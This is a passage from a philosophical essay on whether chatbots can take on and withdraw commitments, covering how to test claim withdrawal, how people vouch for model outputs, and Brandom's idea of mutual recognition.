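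Muhammad's study consists of one exchange with one model, which he alone interpreted, and he did not put the prompts to any people. He concedes that many people would have hedged in the same way, but replies that a person belongs to a practice in which others can later hold her to what she said and treat her revision as binding. This may be true, but it makes the transcript irrelevant. If the model falls short because it has no place in that practice, even a perfect withdrawal in the third reply would not have given it one.

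A better version of the test would begin with a claim that a single fact contradicts. For example, the model might say that all ripe raspberries are red, and the user could show it a reliable description of yellow varieties. The experimenter would record whether the model explicitly withdrew the claim and whether it also withdrew anything it had inferred from it. She would repeat this many times, give people the same task, and have the replies scored by judges who did not know which came from models. The results would show how well models withdraw claims, but whether they can be held to what they say would remain a separate question.

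### Commitments that people underwrite

Several of these philosophers conclude that models produce the outputs and people answer for them. Leighton calls a model's outputs "commitment-apt", meaning that they can serve as claims in a discussion while the commitments belong to people. Developers answer for how they trained the model and what they disclosed about it, the organisations that deploy it for where they use it, and users for what they chose to rely on. Sparrow and Flenady's vouching is similar. They say that the voucher does not need a complete explanation of how the machine works. It may be enough that she has watched it perform reliably, as long as her peers regard her as a good judge.

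They compare the rules for vouching to the common law, in which a judge's decision sets a standard that later judges can overturn. A community may decide that radiologists can vouch for a certain program, then change its mind after the program misses several tumours. Reliability may also be the wrong criterion. If a police force uses a program's predictions to justify arrests in a neighbourhood it already over-polices, residents can object even if the program works as its makers claim.

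A publisher could vouch for a model's answers as a group without checking each one. Suppose the publisher tests a model, finds that the model is right 99% of the time, and uses it to write 1,000 answers for a textbook. The publisher is then entitled to say that nearly all the answers are right, but it should expect about ten mistakes and doesn't know where they are. A teacher who wants to know whether 91 is prime needs someone to vouch for that particular answer. Either the publisher checks every answer, which removes much of the point of using the model, or the teacher has to check this one herself.

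Users can also keep score on a chatbot without supposing that it has taken on any commitments. The teacher can note that it said 91 was prime, work out what else follows, and point out where it contradicts itself. Readers do the same with characters in a detective novel. Brandom thinks having a status requires more than this, because recognition has to be mutual. According to Sparrow and Flenady, his example is that someone is a good chess player only if she is recognised as one by people whose judgement of chess she also recognises. So it matters whether chatbots can keep score on people too, and to some extent they can. When a model challenged the expert on PROV-O, the expert withdrew a claim.

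That does not show that the expert owed the model an answer. If the teacher tells a chatbot that 91 is prime and it replies that 7 times 13 is 91, she should change her worksheet. But she would have the same reason to change it if she had found the multiplication written on a desk.
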